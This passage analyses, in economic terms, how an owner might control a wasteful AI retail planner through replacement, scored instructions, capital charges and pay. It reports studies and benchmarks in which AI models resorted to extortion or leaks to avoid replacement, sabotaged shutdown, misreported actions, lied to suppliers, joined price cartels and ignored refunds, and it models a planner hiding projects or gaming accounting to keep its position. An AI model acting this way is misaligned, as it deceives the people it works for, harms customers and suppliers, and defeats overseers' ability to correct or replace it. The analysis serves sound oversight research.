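The formula for career concerns also shows why the motive would be weak in a single planner, even one that wanted to keep its contract. If customers pool the results of *N* shops that run on the same version, each shop's result has a weight of v / (Nv + n). With 999 shops and v equal to n, the weight is one in a thousand. A planner that cared only about its own shop could waste money there and hardly affect the version's reputation. The developer has more reason to care, because even a small loss of reputation affects all 999 contracts.

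A public record is also useful only if it measures the right thing. Customers who report that revenue and profit both rose would give the wasteful retail planner an excellent reference, and its developer would then have a reason to make the next version even more inclined to expand. Results also depend on what each owner ordered, so a version might get the blame for a mandate that no owner should have given a planner.

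The planner should not write the record on which its reputation is based. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that, in their final reports, some models misdescribed what they had done. One called a transfer of credits "finance-approved" when finance had not approved it. These mismatches do not prove that the models meant to deceive, but a reputation based on such reports would be unreliable.

### Removing bad planners

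Replacing agents can improve results in two ways. Selection removes the bad agents and keeps the good ones, and it works even on an agent that doesn't know it could be replaced. Deterrence changes how an agent behaves because it wants to avoid removal.

Suppose half of the available planners each waste $2.4m a year and the other half waste nothing. Each year the owner reviews the accounts and replaces any planner that looks wasteful. The owner correctly replaces 80% of the wasteful planners and mistakenly replaces 10% of the good ones. Each replacement is drawn at random from the same pool.

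| Year | Chance that the planner is wasteful | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $1.20m |
| 2 | 33% | $0.78m |
| 3 | 23% | $0.55m |
| Long run | 11% | $0.27m |

The owner avoids more than three quarters of the loss through selection alone, without deterring anyone. Selection may even work better on planners than on managers, because an owner can test a hundred planners in a simulated shop before choosing one, then run as many copies of it as the business needs.

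The arithmetic holds only if planners differ. Replacing one with another copy of the same version changes nothing. A different version may not help either if the order to grow is causing the overspending, because any planner that follows that order will spend the whole $10m. An owner who has replaced three planners and still has the same $2.4m loss has reason to examine the order.

The owner also has to choose planners by the value they create. A planner that funds everything will have higher revenue than one that returns the $4m, so an owner who keeps the planner that produces the fastest growth will keep the most wasteful one.

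### A planner that minds replacement

The threat of replacement deters a planner only if the planner counts replacement as a loss. It might do so even if it feels no fear, because continued operation could help it reach its goal. Tarsney also describes a related argument that an agent will want to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one.

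A retail planner that cares only about revenue has no reason to resist a successor that would sell more, but it does have a reason to resist the one the owner most needs, a thriftier planner that would cancel the weak projects.

Suppose the weak projects would bring in $5m of sales this year, and dismissal would cost the planner $10m of sales it expects to add later. The owner dismisses the planner after discovering the weak projects. The chance of discovery is 80% if the planner funds them openly and 20% if it can hide them.

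| The planner's choice | Expected sales lost |
| --- | --- |
| Drop the weak projects | $5m |
| Fund them openly | $8m |
| Fund them and hide them | $2m |

The threat makes the planner drop the projects unless it can hide them. In that case the threat makes things worse, because the planner conceals projects it would otherwise have funded openly, where a reviewer might have found them. Human managers are also tempted to hide projects, but a manager who falsifies the accounts also risks prison and the end of her career.

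A planner due for replacement in a month has few future sales to lose, so it resembles a manager about to retire. Developers release new versions often, and a planner that expected to be replaced soon would have little reason to change its behaviour.

The owner can get the benefits of selection while giving the planner less reason to hide things. For example, the owner could end every planner's contract on a fixed date, whatever its results, and use the results only to choose the next planner. A planner that knew this would not expect to extend its stay by hiding waste. It might still try to influence the choice of successor, so it should not control the records.

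### Experiments with replacement and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed language models in fictional companies with access to email and sensitive information. In one condition, the company planned to replace the model with a newer version. In another, the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as extortion or leaks when nothing else would prevent replacement or achieve the goal.

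If a model harms the company only because its goal conflicts with the company's plans, it has shown attachment to the goal, but that is not evidence of whether it minds being replaced. A model that does harm when facing replacement without such a conflict is at least acting as though staying in place matters.

Even the second result is not evidence that threats discipline models. The scenarios ruled out harmless responses, so a model could not keep its position by doing better work. They tested whether models resist a threat, but the retail owner wants to know whether a planner would respond to one by spending less. The settings were also artificial, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that manipulating whether the models believed they were being tested changed their behaviour.

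*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) studied shutdown more directly. It reported high rates of sabotage when models working on simple maths tasks faced shutdown before finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) asked in the title of their follow-up whether the cause was "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity". According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' summary of the exchange, ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour.

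A model told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to determine which instruction takes priority. If it gets this wrong, it may prevent the shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. The retail owner could cause the same confusion by telling the planner to grow revenue without limit and, in another message, to stop on Friday. The owner can easily add a sentence giving the stop order priority, but does not need to rely on that sentence if the bank and the server company enforce the stop.

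*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, March 2026) tested models for self-preservation, resource acquisition and attempts to protect their goals. It found low rates of these behaviours under realistic conditions, but the rates were highly sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. A growth mandate might have a similar effect, since the planner would have reason to look for opportunities nobody has listed.

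The *Instrumental Choices* experiment included two jobs in which a machine was about to shut down or a training run was about to end. One asked the model to complete and submit some analyses before the machine shut down, and the forbidden shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. This job and two others produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. However, the models seem to have taken the shortcuts to get the work done. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that 83 were attempts to complete the task, and in 78 of these the model's own text connected the shortcut to the task.

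If models feared an ending for its own sake, misconduct should also have risen in the version where nothing would carry over afterwards, but it did not. With so few cases, the test could have missed a small effect. A model's written explanation may also differ from the real cause of its behaviour, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cannot rule out that some models were playing a role. These results give an owner little reason to expect that today's models will fight replacement in routine work, or that the prospect of replacement will improve their spending.

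### A test of deterrence

An owner who threatens, "I will replace you if you fund projects that return less than 10%," also tells the planner what return is required. If overspending then falls, the planner may have understood the order better. An experiment would need to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the clearer order, giving every group the same cash and the same list of projects.

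| What the planner learns | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- |
| Only the order to grow revenue | How much it overspends without help |
| The owner does not want projects below 10% | The effect of the information |
| The same, and its use ends on a fixed date whatever it does | The effect of mentioning replacement |
| The same, but its use ends only if it funds such projects | The effect of the threat |

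If spending on weak projects is $4m in the first group and $1m in each of the others, the information accounts for the whole reduction and the threat adds nothing. If the fourth group spends only $0.2m, the threat has a further effect. Researchers would have to take these figures from the bank and the suppliers to count any money the planner had hidden.

Researchers could also test whether the planner weighs its future, as a manager with career concerns does, by telling some planners in the fourth group that they have at most a month left and others that they could stay for two years. If the threat works through fear of losing future revenue, it should restrain the second set more. If both sets behave alike, the planners are probably treating the threat as a strongly worded instruction. The owner could still use the threat, but would do better to put the 10% in the order and reserve replacement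 for choosing between planners.

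## What incentive pay could mean for an AI planner

An owner can tell a planner what they want by putting the required 10% return in the order. Companies face a further problem with managers, who may know what the owners want and still prefer something else. Companies use incentive pay to change that preference, but it has sometimes encouraged the expansion it was supposed to prevent.

### Pay that rewards size

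Incentive pay is meant to curb over-expansion by making managers share the owners' losses. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) found that American chief executives' wealth changed by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting salary, bonus, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. Most of this came from shares the executive held.

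Suppose a human manager runs the retail unit with a stake of that size. The yearly overspending destroys $2.4m of value and costs the manager about $7,800. If the manager values the extra staff and status that come with the weak projects at $100,000, the overspending continues. Stopping it would take a stake of about $42 per $1,000, or 13 times as large. The top managers in the leveraged buyouts Jensen described, who held 15 to 20 percent of the equity, would together have lost at least $360,000 from the same overspending.

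The $3.25 is an average from the 1970s and 1980s. Hall and Liebman (1998), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, found a much stronger link between pay and performance after companies began granting more share options. A small stake can also matter in a very large company, where a $100m mistake would cost the average chief executive in Jensen and Murphy's study $325,000.

Other parts of a manager's pay may reward expansion. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, compared chief executives after adjusting for their companies' share returns. Those who had expanded their companies most by issuing new shares over the previous three years earned about a third more than those who had expanded least. High share returns also led to higher pay, but only to the extent that the company kept the money rather than paying it out as dividends.

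This is a correlation, and a board may pay more because a larger company is harder to run, but the manager's incentive is the same either way. If expanding the retail unit raised a $600,000 salary by 5%, the extra $30,000 a year would far exceed the $7,800. A manager who returned the $4m to the owner would get no such raise.

### When only one task is measured

Paying for value instead of size would help, but value is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took their warning about measurable goals from this work.

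In the model, the worker does a reasonable amount of each task even without a bonus, so a bonus that draws her attention to the measured task can reduce the work the employer gets on the others.

Let *B₁* be the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, *B₂* the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *k* the hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an extra measured hour is

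B₁ − kB₂.

The best reward for an extra hour on sales is the value of that hour to the employer minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose an hour on sales is worth $100, an hour on complaints is worth $60, and each extra hour on sales takes half an hour from complaints. The best reward is then $70. If an hour on complaints is instead worth $120 and each extra hour on sales displaces a full one, the formula gives −$20, and the employer should pay no bonus for sales.

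Holmström and Milgrom's full formula reduces the bonus further when results depend on luck and the worker dislikes risk, because the employer has to compensate her for an uncertain income. An AI planner may not need this compensation. That would remove one reason to keep its incentives weak, but strong incentives could still lead it to neglect the unmeasured task. An owner can also tell an AI planner to "maximise profit" without paying it a bonus, which makes it tempting to give the planner a single figure as its only goal.

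### Three things called pay

In discussions of AI, people use "reward" for at least three things, which differ in who controls them and what they do.

- A developer's training program gives a model a numerical reward for its outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. This shapes what the system pursues. The retail owner, who rents a finished model, has no control over it.
- An owner can state a score in the planner's instructions, such as revenue or profit. The planner receives nothing when the score rises. It pursues the score only because training has made it follow instructions.
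- An owner can let the planner keep resources, such as money or computing time, and use them later as it likes. Only this resembles a wage, because it motivates the planner only if the planner wants something the resources can buy.

An AI's training can conflict with its instructions. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office was supposed to make money but kept giving discounts, probably because its training had rewarded helpfulness. An owner therefore cannot assume that telling an AI planner to maximize a score will override everything it learned in training.

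Letting the planner keep resources has a different problem, which is that it could cost the owner as much as it saves. The human manager above would drop the weak projects for a bonus of $150,000, and the owner would still gain $2.25m. This works because running the projects is worth far less to the manager than the money they waste. A planner that cares only about revenue would value money for the revenue it can buy. It would drop $4m of spending only if the reward let it buy at least as much revenue some other way. If the other opportunities are no better than the weak projects, the reward would have to be about $4m, and the owner would save nothing.

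For most owners, this leaves the score in the order as the closest thing to incentive pay that they can use.

### Charging the planner for capital

Suppose the owner replaces "grow revenue" with an order to maximize profit after a capital charge, which is a deduction for the cost of the capital used. At a 10% rate, the charge is $0.10m a year for each $1m the planner has invested.

| Projects | Capital | Yearly return | Charge at 10% | Left after the charge |
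| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | $6m | $0.90m | $0.60m | +$0.30m |
| Weak | $4m | $0.16m | $0.40m | −$0.24m |
| Both | $10m | $1.06m | $1.00m | +$0.06m |

The weak projects increase ordinary profit by $0.16m but reduce profit after the charge by $0.24m, so the planner refuses them. Dividing the last column by the 10% cost of capital gives the same $3.0m gain and $2.4m loss as before. The charge turns the loss into a yearly cost that the planner has been told to avoid.

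The charge also gives the planner a reason to return spare cash, which a modest revenue target does not. If the planner left the $4m in a bank account at 3% interest, it would earn $0.12m and pay a charge of $0.40m, so returning the money would raise its score by $0.28m.

The planner should be told to maximise the amount of money left after the charge. An order only to keep that amount above zero would let it fund everything, because the good projects cover the losses on the weak ones with $0.06m to spare. An order to earn the highest percentage return would give it a reason to fund too little. If one $1m project earned 20%, the planner could raise its average return by refusing all the projects that earn 15%.

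### What the charge leaves out

The weak projects pass if the accounts show less than $1.6m of capital for them, because the 10% charge on $1.6m equals the $0.16m they earn. A planner could keep the recorded capital below that by leasing equipment instead of buying it, if the accounts don't count leases as capital and the early rent is low. It could also use servers that another department pays for. If only $1m of the $4m appears in the accounts, the charge falls to $0.10m and the projects seem to add $0.06m a year, although they still cost the owner $0.24m.

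Slow projects cause a different error. Suppose a $100,000 project earns nothing for two years and then $22,000 a year forever. It is worth about $182,000 today, but it reduces the score by $10,000 in each of the first two years. A planner judged only on this year's score would refuse it. The owner could judge the planner over a longer period, but would then have to wait longer to find out how well it had done.

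The charge also covers only capital, so if the planner refused $0.2m of refunds that customers were entitled to, its profit after the charge would rise by $0.2m. Better accounting for leases would not change this. Whether a planner would do this depends on the model, and a well-known simulation gives some evidence.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

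The instructions tell the model that it should maximise its profits and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Claude World (2026), a website that covered the test of Claude Opus 4.6, quotes a blunter order: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Either way, the balance is a score set in the instructions, and the model doesn't keep the money.

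Vending-Bench is a poor test of over-expansion because every dollar spent lowers the bank balance until it is earned back. Given the same instruction, the retail planner would reject even the good projects, since $6m spent on them returns only $0.9m in the first year. The simulation is more useful for showing what a model neglects when it is judged on a single figure.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average scores from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

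The table compares seven models. The balances come from models running a vending machine alone. Some of the conduct occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
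| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined price cartels, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

Because models often misremember, Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 met that test when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly the reduced amounts.

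Honesty and earnings show no clear relationship here. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied, and the model with the lowest balance in this group also quoted real prices. A comparison of seven models that differ in skill cannot settle whether misconduct raises earnings, but GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must cheat to do well.

Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in July 2026, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the uncertainty in either average. The record came from solo runs, so breaking truces with rivals did not produce it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) nonetheless ties the record to the competitive games, in which Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports the solo and competitive results separately,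 and in the competitive games Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports some price-fixing but none of the deception found in other recent Claude models. Most of the business problems Andon Labs describes have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better with less reasoning time, perhaps because it filled its working memory more slowly and so forgot less.

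Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of AI agents, including one of resistance to instructions planted in text the agent reads. This might help explain why swindlers did so well against it.

### Refunds as the unmeasured task

Dealing with customers who received faulty goods is a second task for the AI, and the score does not reward it. Refunds lower the balance, and reading the customers' emails takes attention from sales. The conflict is sharper than in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where the unmeasured task only competes for the worker's attention. TechRepublic reports that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save both money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and had no clear penalty.

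Across six arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. If the $655 covers the same six games, refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its balance of about $7,400. Opus 5 gained little by refusing refunds and still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier arena comparison, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each had hundreds of refund requests. GPT-5.5 reportedly granted all of them and Opus 4.7 granted none, and GPT-5.5 made more money.

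In a real shop, most of the cost of refusing refunds would come later. Suppose 200 customers each ask for $3, the planner ignores them all, and half never come back. If each lost customer would have brought in $20 of profit over the following years, the planner saves $600 but costs the owner $2,000. The year-end balance includes the whole saving but only part of the loss.

The owner could penalize this by deducting, say, $10 from the score for each valid refund the planner refuses. Someone would still have to decide which refunds were valid, and it should not be a planner judged on profit. A deduction also works only if the planner expects the owner to find out about the refusals. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down a proposal to collude because it feared bad consequences, whereas earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model that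 is motivated by fear of consequences may behave well under a deduction but stop once it concludes that nobody is checking.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest a better solution. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong incentive for the first kind of task doesn't draw effort from the second. The retail owner could have a separate agent handle refunds from an account that doesn't affect the planner's score, and judge that agent on whether it follows the refund policy. The planner would then have nothing to gain by ignoring customers. But it might be less careful to avoid faulty goods, so the owner would have to deduct from its score any refunds that its own purchases caused.

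Holmström and Milgrom also find that when performance is hard to measure, employers may do better to restrict what a worker may do than to pay for results. One such restriction is a flat ban on quoting a price that no supplier has offered. A program could enforce much of the ban by comparing the planner's emails with the quotes the planner has received.

### Whether the order invites misconduct

One objection to drawing strong conclusions from these results is that the models did what they were told. An order to do whatever it takes, with a promise to judge only the balance, sounds like permission to act ruthlessly. People who lie in board games are not usually dishonest in business, and the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation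 anyway".

The objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain why models given the same task behaved so differently. GPT-6 Astra had the same reason to lie to suppliers as GPT-6 Sol, but did not. The models also didn't treat everything as permitted. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it, and it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it later in the same run. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easily someone would detect it.

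The wording of the order matters to the retail owner because a growth mandate also specifies one figure and leaves out everything else, so a planner could read it as the same kind of permission. The results are therefore better evidence of what such an order might produce than of how these models behave when someone asks them for help with an email.

Clearer instructions might prevent some of the misconduct. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark, on AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But in the simulated markets described earlier, a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. An instruction about refunds may work more like the one against coercion, since a policy such as "refund any customer whose item was faulty" is specific and easy to follow.

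A test could run each model under the original order, under the same order with that refund policy added, and under the original order with unpaid refunds deducted from the score. If adding the policy was enough to make the models pay, they had probably read the original order as making refunds optional. If only the deduction worked, they would be treating the score as the part of the order they had to follow, and an owner would have to prevent each kind of harm or penalize it in the score.

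The owner also needs to know who bears the loss. A fake quote that gets a discount harms the supplier but makes money for the owner, as the simulated cartels did. It can still hurt the owner later through lawsuits or lost trust. Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The arena had a channel for reporting problems to management, but every message got the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

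### Letting AI systems own property

Vending-Bench is weak evidence about wages because the models could not keep what they earned. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose something much closer to a wage. They argue that the law should let some advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

Salib and Goldstein are thinking of capable systems whose goals differ from ours. If people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking first, and people who expect this have a reason to act before it does. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Contract and property rights would let the two sides trade profitably again and again, so each would lose future gains by attacking the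 other. The right to sue matters because an AI system has no reason to work for a promised payment if people can refuse to pay.

Suppose an AI system can earn $1m a year honestly, or steal $4m once, after which nobody will deal with it again. If the arrangement has a probability *q* of surviving from one year to the next, honest work is worth 1/(1 − *q*) million dollars on average, which is more than $4m when *q* is above 75%. The system then has a reason to behave well even if it doesn't share our values, and nobody has to know exactly what it wants as long as money helps it get it.

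The same calculation supports the main objection, which is that the promise of future pay is weakest for the systems that could do the most damage, unless their honest earnings grow as fast as their opportunities to steal. If the system becomes capable enough to steal $40m while its wage stays the same, *q* has to exceed 97.5%. If it can also escape punishment and carry on trading under another name, it has even less to lose.

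Property also gives an AI system resources that its principal cannot take back. Suppose the owner pays the retail planner 10% of the $3m in value it can create each year by funding only the good projects. If the planner invests its $0.3m each year at 15%, it will have about $6.1m after ten years. The owner's spending limit would not apply to that money, and the planner could use it to rent servers or launch agents that the owner has not approved. Whether this harms the owner depends on the planner's goals, which the owner was unsure about to begin with.

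Supporters' best argument for paying an AI planner is that a system with its own goals may acquire resources anyway, and it is better for it to do so openly and under contract. This argument depends on the planner having such goals. The evidence from *Instrumental Choices* fits models that take resources mainly to finish a task. For a planner of that kind, a wage would solve no existing conflict and could create a conflict of loyalty.

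An owner who suspected that a planner had goals of its own could make a more cautious offer. An outside trustee could hold the planner's earnings, release them only after an audit of several years' results, and refuse to spend them on computing power or other agents. Each restriction makes the money safer for the owner to pay and less useful to the planner. Money that the trustee would spend only on charity, for example, would influence only a planner that cared about the charity.
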